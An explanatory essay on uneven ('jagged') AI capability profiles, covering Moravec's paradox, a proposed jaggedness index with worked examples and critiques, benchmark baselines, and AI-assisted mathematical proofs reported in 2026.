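# Uneven AI capabilities in science and the arts, and what they mean for defining AGI

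## What an uneven capability profile is and where the idea came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some things far better than most people and other things far worse, and they improve at different speeds in different domains. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Jaggedness complicates the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, because a system may reach human level in one domain years before it reaches it in another.

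Mathematics and music offer a possible example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge developed the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it was certified the next day by the organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Some AI-written songs have topped charts, but it is much less clear whether they move listeners as a great artist's songs do. AI may be superhuman at proofs and ordinary at songs. Or listeners may respond just as strongly to AI songs until they are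 told that AI wrote them, in which case the audience accounts for part of the gap.

In 2025, informed observers doubted AI's abilities in both science and art. Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) quoted Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, who called AI researchers "yes-men on servers", good at hard questions with known answers but unable to ask new ones. Axios considered compelling art from AI "even more unlikely". Twenty months later, the Riemann proof had removed much of the doubt about science, but Wolf's point still partly held because Riemann had asked the question 167 years earlier. The doubt about art has to be judged on separate evidence.

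### The basic terms

A capability is something a system can do to a given standard, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. Researchers usually estimate capabilities with benchmarks, sets of test items that together probe one ability. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives two examples from mathematics: GSM8K, which has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level.

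A score of 80 per cent means little without a human baseline, the group of people whose results on the same test are used for comparison. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes two main choices of baseline: a representative sample of adults, or a sample of experts. The choice matters a good deal when comparing AI's ability to write proofs with its ability to write songs. Very few adults can prove a new theorem or write a song that makes a stranger cry, so an AI system might look strong at both when compared with the average adult. The suspected gap appears only when the system is compared with the best mathematicians and songwriters.

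A capability profile lists how well a system performs in each domain. Morris and colleagues give a short example for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, which scored well above the average human contestant on a mathematics competition but well below the average person on a set of visual puzzles. They call a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, and they propose an index that measures this difference as a single number.

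A narrow AI system does only one kind of task, so its capability profile has a single spike. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Deep Blue's special-purpose chips matched a general-purpose computer executing 3 trillion instructions per second at chess, but the machine had only about one three-thousandth of that power for anything else.

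Nobody found this puzzling, because IBM had built the machine to play chess. The puzzle came with large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast quantities of text and will attempt almost any request someone can put into words. A single LLM will try proofs, legal letters and song lyrics, so its purpose no longer explains where it fails. This range is also why people began to ask whether such systems were close to AGI, a term whose definitions differ on how broad and how skilled a system must be, and how much its weak spots should count.

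### Moravec's paradox

Researchers noticed decades before LLMs that how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible to reproduce. Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and others made similar remarks in the 1980s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates the point with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at the cat task until the 2010s.

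Moravec explained this by evolution. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. Seeing and moving feel easy because the machinery behind them is so good, and an engineer who wants to copy them has to reproduce all that machinery. People are not very good at abstract thought, which is why it feels hard and why a machine can match them at it more easily.

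The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan argues that AI researchers look at only two corners of this plot. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image, because there is nothing left to study. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or picking hit songs, because nobody makes progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which guarantees an inverse relationship. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a stock example of the paradox until deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) produced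 a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012.

This criticism seems right about the strong version of the paradox, in which whatever is easy for people will be hard for machines. It applies much less to Erdil's version, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. Jaggedness requires only this weaker version. But the weaker version doesn't predict which particular skills machines will find hard, and even the strong version is awkward to apply to songs. Almost everyone responds to music without effort, but hardly anyone can write it well, so songwriting could be classed as either easy or hard for people.

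### From the jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first posted in September 2023. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, they randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting.

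About half of the consultants did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, including thinking up products, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks on average than those without it, finished them 25.1 per cent faster, and produced answers that graders scored more than 40 per cent higher in quality.

The other half received a business case and had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The experimenters deliberately made the spreadsheet look complete while putting details that changed the conclusion in notes from interviews with company staff. GPT-4 tended to miss those details. About 84 per cent of the consultants working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using it, depending on the group. The average fall was 19 percentage points.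 The case did not look much harder to a consultant than the shoe tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore described a "jagged technological frontier", a boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does poorly.

The experiment measured people working with AI, so the 19 points reflect both GPT-4's tendency to give bad answers and the consultants' willingness to accept them. It also relied on a single task designed to make the model fail, which can show that some tasks lie beyond the frontier but not where the frontier runs. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and the frontier has moved a long way since. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, later said in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that hard mathematics had been "famously outside the frontier until recently".

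The phrase "jagged intelligence" appeared ten months after the consultants paper, in *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy wrote that the best LLMs could solve complex mathematical problems yet wrongly answer which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. They also made senseless moves at noughts and crosses. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, counted two letters "r" in "barrier", which has three. Systems that could name thousands of kinds of dog or flower could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy presented the phrase as his own. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the consultants paper, and twenty minutes later Karpathy acknowledged that the phrase might have been a half-memory of it.

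The change of noun from "frontier" to "intelligence" matters more than who gets credit for the idea. A frontier is a line through a set of tasks, and a manager can deal with it by learning which ones to hand over. "Intelligence" refers to the system itself. Karpathy's post contrasts AI systems with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities it describes as "all highly correlated" and growing together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy offered no data for this, though it is a strong claim about both people and machines. Karpathy did not think the unevenness was fundamental and expected more work on training to deal with it, especially work on models' poor sense of what they do and do not know. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic in late 2025. In remarks quoted by Mitchell, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called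 the problem "very fundamental".

### What jaggedness is not

Jaggedness is different from unreliability, though people often call a system "jagged" when it is merely unreliable. Salesforce, the business software company, defines jaggedness by whether AI performs consistently on simple tasks that untrained people can do. A chatbot that gets the same sum right seven times in ten is unreliable at that task. If it also succeeded seven times in ten at everything else, and people did too, its profile would be perfectly smooth. A system that always proved the theorem and always misjudged the circles would be perfectly consistent but very jagged.

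Whether a model looks unreliable or uneven depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190 whatever the size of the fruit, but models did much worse on problems with such remarks than on the originals. A model with these results looks unreliable if all the problems count as arithmetic, but it appears to have a strength and a weakness if problems with distractions count as a separate task.

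Human specialisation also looks like jaggedness, but a specialist's weaknesses are ordinary ones. No one is equally good at everything, which is why Morris and colleagues use groups of people as their baseline. A concert pianist may be hopeless at calculus but still has the common sense that nearly every adult has. In late 2025, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told chatbots that a car needed repair and that the repair shop was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express carried in April 2026. A few months before Weeraman's test, AI from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it would be hard to find a person who could do that but would make the chatbots' mistake about the car.

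Jaggedness describes how uneven a system's abilities are, not how strong they are. An early chatbot that performed like a weak pupil in every subject, equally far below the average person in history, algebra and drawing, would score zero on the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose. So would a system equally far above people at everything. A fall in jaggedness is therefore not in itself progress, and jaggedness can rise when a system improves greatly in a domain where it was already strong.

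### One rising level, or many separate ones

Arguments about jaggedness draw on two pictures of how AI advances. In one, AI has a single general capability, and everything else improves as it grows. Moravec gave this picture its best-known image in 1998, describing computer performance as water slowly flooding a landscape of human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

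This picture already contains an uneven profile. At any moment some land is deep under water and some is dry, although there is only one water level. Someone who expects the water to cover all the land eventually can therefore accept every example of jaggedness so far as a matter of timing. Mollick describes a current version of the idea, from the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI may stay relatively bad at some things, but if human ability is more or less fixed and AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even in its weak areas.

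In the other picture, no common water level exists, and each domain advances for its own reasons. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, told the New York Times that AI lacks general intelligence and instead has "a lot of different skills". The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists even in people, arguing that different problems call for different abilities and that these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapid change in their minds makes them poor long-term planners. Mollick also leans towards this view, and suggests that AI may become extremely capable without ever fully overlapping with what people do. Mollick gives the example of memory. LLMs do not permanently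 learn from new tasks, and a system with that gap could be superhuman in many areas and still unable to do many ordinary jobs.

If AI capability has a single level, the Riemann proof is also evidence about music, because the same rise that reached number theory should in time reach whatever it takes to move a listener. If domains advance separately, the proof is evidence only about mathematics and perhaps nearby fields, and anyone who wants to know about songs will have to study songs. The truth could also be in between, with part of each gain common to all domains and part specific to one. Both views allow for spikes and gaps, so testing one system at one time cannot show which is right. Researchers could find out by studying whether systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest, and whether improvement in one domain also improves others.

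## How unevenness is measured

Either study would need scores that are comparable across domains, which raw benchmark results are not. For example, 13 out of 15 in a mathematics contest cannot be compared directly with 41 per cent on a set of visual puzzles. In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed a way to put such results on a common scale and calculate their jaggedness index from them. They worked through a small example and left the measurement of real systems to later research.

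### Choosing the domains and the people

Anyone measuring unevenness must first decide which domains to include. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. The first divides ability as psychologists do, into about ten to twenty broad categories such as reasoning and memory. These are few enough to fit on a chart, but an employer cannot tell from a high memory score what a system can do at work. The second lists practical skills such as writing or coding. These are easier to interpret but much harder to list in full. The European Commission's catalogue has about 14,000 skills, and anyone who picks twenty of them has to defend the choice. The third lists what people use AI for. This suits policymakers but lags behind the technology, because uses can be counted only after people adopt a system.

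How much musical ability counts depends on which list of abilities is used. Morris and colleagues include creativity among their examples of practical skills. Two months later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, set out ten faculties, ranging from perception, attention and memory to problem solving and social cognition. It leaves out creativity because the quality of a new work is "highly subjective and domain specific", and proposes testing some of the processes behind creativity instead, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking. The list does cover producing sound, but the only sound it describes is speech, so a system's profile would barely change if it learned to compose music better than anyone alive.

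The next choice is the human baseline. Morris and colleagues allow two, average adults and experts, and think experts are more useful where a skill has consequences for safety or the economy. For example, they would compare a model's coding with that of professional programmers when the worry is cyberattacks. Burnell and colleagues choose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Readers also need to know who was in the comparison group. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

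### From raw scores to one number

With the domains and the people settled, the method converts each score into a z-score, which is the distance from the human average measured in human standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average.) It then clips extreme values:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here i labels the task, xᵢ is the model's score on it, μᵢ is the average human score and σᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores. C is the clipping limit, which Morris and colleagues set at 3 for illustration. With that limit, results above 3 become 3 and results below −3 become −3. The clipped value is z′ᵢ, and the list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile.

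The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the values in the profile:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of tasks, z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences over all the tasks. J ranges from zero, for a perfectly even model, to C, for a model with half its results at the upper limit and half at the lower.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for school students who did well in an earlier contest. The average human score was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People averaged 64.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The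 model scored 41 per cent, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, which is 1.50 here.

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 on the contest and 75 per cent on the puzzles. Its z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, so J is 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while J fell by about 0.60, because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weaker. This example illustrates the arithmetic, but two tests are too few to judge how uneven either model is, and Morris and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

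### What the baseline does to the answer

The human figures for the puzzles come from LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*. They paid about 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to try puzzles from the harder half of the collection. Most people received five puzzles and had three attempts at each. They warn that the average could change with different incentives or a broader sample.

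Another problem is that the 22.8 measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, whereas the formula needs a measure of how much people differ in ability. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each of the 400 puzzles, and 22.8 is the standard deviation of those shares. The z-score therefore doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the bottom 16 per cent of people, as Morris and colleagues infer. LeGris and colleagues give no standard deviation across people, but they report that 33.8 per cent of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7 per cent solved none, which implies a standard deviation of at least 33 points. Some of that spread must be luck, because five puzzles is a short test, so the right figure is uncertain. With 33 in the formula, the model's z-score would be about −0.7 and J about 1.3.

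The number of attempts matters too. LeGris and colleagues also report how people did after one and two attempts, and putting those figures into the same formula gives quite different results for the same two models:

| Attempts allowed to people | Human average | Standard deviation | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 64.2% | 22.8 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Two | 60.2% | 23.3 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
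| One | 47.8% | 23.2 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

In every row the newer model comes out smoother, so the direction of change is sturdier than the size of either number.

A larger difficulty is that the example mixes its baselines, comparing the model with selected students in mathematics and with crowd workers in puzzle-solving. If the mathematics baseline were instead average adults, who might get half a question right on average, with a standard deviation of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be 12.7, clipped to 3, and J would rise to 2.01. If the baseline were an elite squad averaging 13 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the z-score would be 0.13 and J would fall to 0.58. These two baselines are invented, but they show that J is nearly meaningless without a description of the people the model is compared with.

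### Peaks that disappear

Clipping stops one very large result from dominating the index, but it can also hide real unevenness. A system with raw z-scores of 10 in mathematics and 4 in translation, a gap of six human standard deviations, would have a J of 3 without clipping. Clipping at 3 reduces both scores to 3, so J is zero. J would stay at zero even if the mathematics score rose from 10 to 40. This is a serious weakness in an index meant partly to warn of sudden spikes in ability.

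Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary". They suggest tying it to a human landmark, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). That would make the limit easier to explain, but the measure would still miss growth beyond it. They also mention replacing averages with medians, but medians resist extreme values, so a lone peak would still count for little. Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of people a system outperforms instead of z-scores. This avoids assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, but it cannot show further gains once a system outperforms everyone.

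Often a system reaches a test's maximum score even earlier. A perfect 15 on AIME 2025 gives a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives 1.57. A system with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of 0.47, which looks like a moderate imbalance but comes entirely from the tests' different maximum z-scores. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still get at most 15 on AIME, so its score could not reflect that ability. Measuring superhuman mathematics this way would require harder problems on which the human average is still above zero.

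### Which tests, and which system

J gives every task equal weight, so an ability counts for more when more of the tasks test it. If the example had four mathematics tests at 1.99 and one puzzle test at −1.02, J would drop from 1.50 to 1.20 with no change in the model. This matters in practice because mathematics tests are plentiful and cheap to mark, while Burnell and colleagues find that the available tests for attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps.

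Even tests with nearly the same name can lead to opposite conclusions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A profile of the model's abilities could therefore list visual puzzles as a great strength or an apparent weakness, depending on which test was used.

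The 30.2 per cent is also a different kind of score, because it depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a human. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent even though it finished the level. At the launch in March, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, not the average, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

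Scores also depend on whether the model is tested alone or with the software around it. Morris and colleagues compare the bare model with people working unaided, but a model normally runs inside software that manages its memory and its access to tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Those two settings therefore accounted for part of what looked like a severe weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low score, since the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

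By September the gap had largely closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system and giving human participants the same tools. That seems the better choice for finding out what AI can do in practice, though the results then also depend on the software around the model.

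J also uses one average score per task, so it misses a lot of unevenness within tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, starts from the common experience of getting a correct answer to one question and a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Two models could both average 60 per cent on legal questions and have identical entries in the profile, even if one fails on a recognisable kind of case and the other fails unpredictably. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other irregularities that J does not capture, including cases where models do worse when they use more computation on a problem.

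One alternative is to describe tasks by the capabilities they require. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* describes a method called ADeLe, which profiles benchmarks and models on the same set of broad capabilities and uses the match between them to predict results on unseen tasks. This makes the choice of benchmark less important, though people still have to decide which capabilities to include.

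### Measured against people

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Even a perfectly smooth model would be uneven in the ways people are, such as being far better at recognising faces than at mental arithmetic. The index measures how much a system's profile of abilities differs from a human one, so it is more useful for predicting where users will misjudge the system than for understanding the system itself.

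Some abilities cannot be compared this way. Burnell and colleagues point out that AI systems can already do things people cannot, such as perceiving a scene through lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or producing an image directly. If no human can do a task, the human standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined.

The same problem arises with easy tasks, such as the one where chatbots recommended walking to the repair shop with a car that needed repair. If 99 per cent of adults would get this right, the standard deviation is about 0.1 on a scale where a right answer scores one and a wrong answer zero. A chatbot that always got it wrong would have a z-score of about −10, which the index would clip to −3. If every adult got it right, the formula would again divide by zero. The index therefore works worst for failures at things everybody can do, which are the failures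 that first made people call AI jagged.

### What a score for moving music would need

Adding a line for music to the profile would require measuring elicited emotion, which is what listeners feel in response to a song. The formula would need a scale for it, plus the human average and spread on that scale.

A scale is the easiest of these to get. Researchers could ask listeners to rate from 0 to 10 how much a song moved them, or record bodily signs such as heart rate. One person's 8 may be another's 5, and the step from 8 to 9 may be bigger than the step from 4 to 5, but a large enough group of listeners would still produce a usable average.

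The human average is much harder to determine because it depends on whose songs count. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI system's songs score 5.5. If ordinary adults' songs averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the system's z-score would be 3.5, clipped to 3. Against working songwriters, with an average of 5 and the same standard deviation, it would be 0.5. Against a handful of great artists, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be −5, clipped to −3. The choice of comparison group would therefore move the same songs from the top of the scale to the bottom. It is also unclear whether to use a songwriter's typical work or best work. People remember great artists for a small number of songs, while an AI company can generate thousands and release only the most promising.

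As with the puzzle data, it is easy to use the wrong spread. Ratings vary between songwriters, songs and listeners, but only the variation between songwriters shows how unusual a given level of skill is. If listeners disagreed widely, with a spread of, say, 2.5 points, using that spread in the formula by mistake would shrink the z-score from 0.5 to 0.2. The model's own score may also shift depending on who listeners believe wrote the song, which is known as the disclosure effect.

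The design of a mathematics contest settles most of these questions. Thousands of students solve the same problems under the same rules, every answer is a whole number, and the average and spread can be calculated from the scores. No comparable event has a broad sample of songwriters write for a common audience, and people disagree about who that audience should be. Burnell and colleagues set creativity aside because it is subjective. Listeners' reactions can still be measured, but the results depend on who is listening. Experiments can compare particular AI and human songs for a particular audience, but the results can't be converted into a z-score until someone tests a sample of songwriters as broad as the contest's sample of students.

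## What AI has discovered in science and mathematics

AI's achievements are easier to judge in science than in music, because a proof or calculation is right or wrong whoever reads it. But people use "discovery" to mean proving someone else's conjecture, finding an object or effect that nobody knew about, calculating a difficult result with known methods, or posing a new question or theory. In 2026, AI did much better at some of these than at others, and the amount of human help varied widely.

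### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released in November. The hypothesis states that certain points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero all lie on one line. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this means the primes are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be.

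The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions, N, that an equation can have. It builds a polynomial that equals zero m times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ equals zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m, and more repeats give a tighter limit. The method is hard to adapt because mathematicians find repeats by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

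Alpöge's substitute is a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each replacing one repeat. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. According to Alpöge's note, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a sum over numbers up to X requires a chain of √X lifts, so numbers up to a million require a thousand.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science, and contributed a great deal by deciding which ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them. Claude then did much of the final stage, including mathematics outside Alpöge's expertise. Alpöge has warned that the note's account of those parts draws on a machine-written summary and might make no sense.

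Another company's AI had also made progress towards the full proof. On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls this an important stepping stone, though the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers the full proof a "very big leap forward" from it. The full proof is therefore strong evidence of what a leading mathematician and an AI can do together, which Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* calls "centaur science", but weaker evidence of what AI could have done alone.

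Mowshowitz's post points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes it less of a concern here that companies may publicise whichever problems suit their models, which is one reason to be wary of famous AI proofs.

### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could read the whole proof when it came out, so confidence in it rested on Lean. Lean's kernel, a small part of its code, checks whether each step follows from the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this with an AI model, which is statistical and can produce a plausible argument with a gap in it. The kernel follows fixed rules, so it rejects such an argument.

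A proof can pass a check of its logic and still prove the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers both the logic and the statement. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

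Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also ruled out hidden assumptions. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts came from the checkers rather than the agent. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

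The hypothesis is true, but few people yet know why. Alpöge tried to generate a readable version of the proof and got more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects mathematicians' complaints about this. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof does not answer. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof before understanding it. These complaints do not cast doubt on the proof, but they show that it is possible to prove a theorem without explaining it. A mathematician who proves a theorem without AI can usually explain the main idea to colleagues, so people tend to treat proving and explaining as one achievement.

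### Proofs with less human help

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is better evidence of what AI can do alone. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice means testing 2ⁿ combinations. Computer scientists knew faster algorithms, but the worst-case running times of these still had the form 2ᶜⁿ, where c is a fixed number above zero. The hypothesis said that no algorithm for 3-SAT could avoid exponential growth of this kind.

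OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running-time exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the algorithm also counts the solutions. The proof came on 16 October and the Lean check on the 17th. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result leaves open the more famous P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

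Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours after OpenAI. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models found nearly identical proofs on the same day. Anthropic says its internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A lucky accident is unlikely because two rival models reached the same result, although both may have benefited from the same recent mathematics.

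People still contributed the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed more than 25 years earlier, and three researchers spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that a human who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, and that this thinking is often more valuable than the solution. He expects AI to take over much or most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least until the following year's models arrive.

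The refutation worked by producing an algorithm, but AI has also proved that no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can exist. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* covers Valiant's 1979 conjecture about two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large grid. An internal Claude model proved that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications, and the proof has passed Lean's checks. The proof had to rule out every possible algorithm of this kind, which a search through candidates could never do.

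The person who starts the work does not have to be a mathematician either. Before the full Riemann proof, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, a staff member with no mathematical background, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude, which tried 650 ideas without success. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, running calculations against known zeros of the zeta function. It found a new lower bound, which is a partial result, but did not prove the hypothesis.

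### Finding unknown objects

A mathematician can also settle a conjecture by finding a single counterexample. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's models, had found one for the Jacobian conjecture. This conjecture, formally set out in 1939, concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or squash space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the process. Fable found formulas that meet this condition but cannot be reversed by polynomial formulas.

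The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not very impressed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he argues that a counterexample differs from a proof because there are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can. This is a fair point about how little a lone counterexample explains, but it seems less convincing as an account of why AI succeeded. Mathematicians had fast computers for decades and did not find the formulas, so something must have guided the search towards the right ones.

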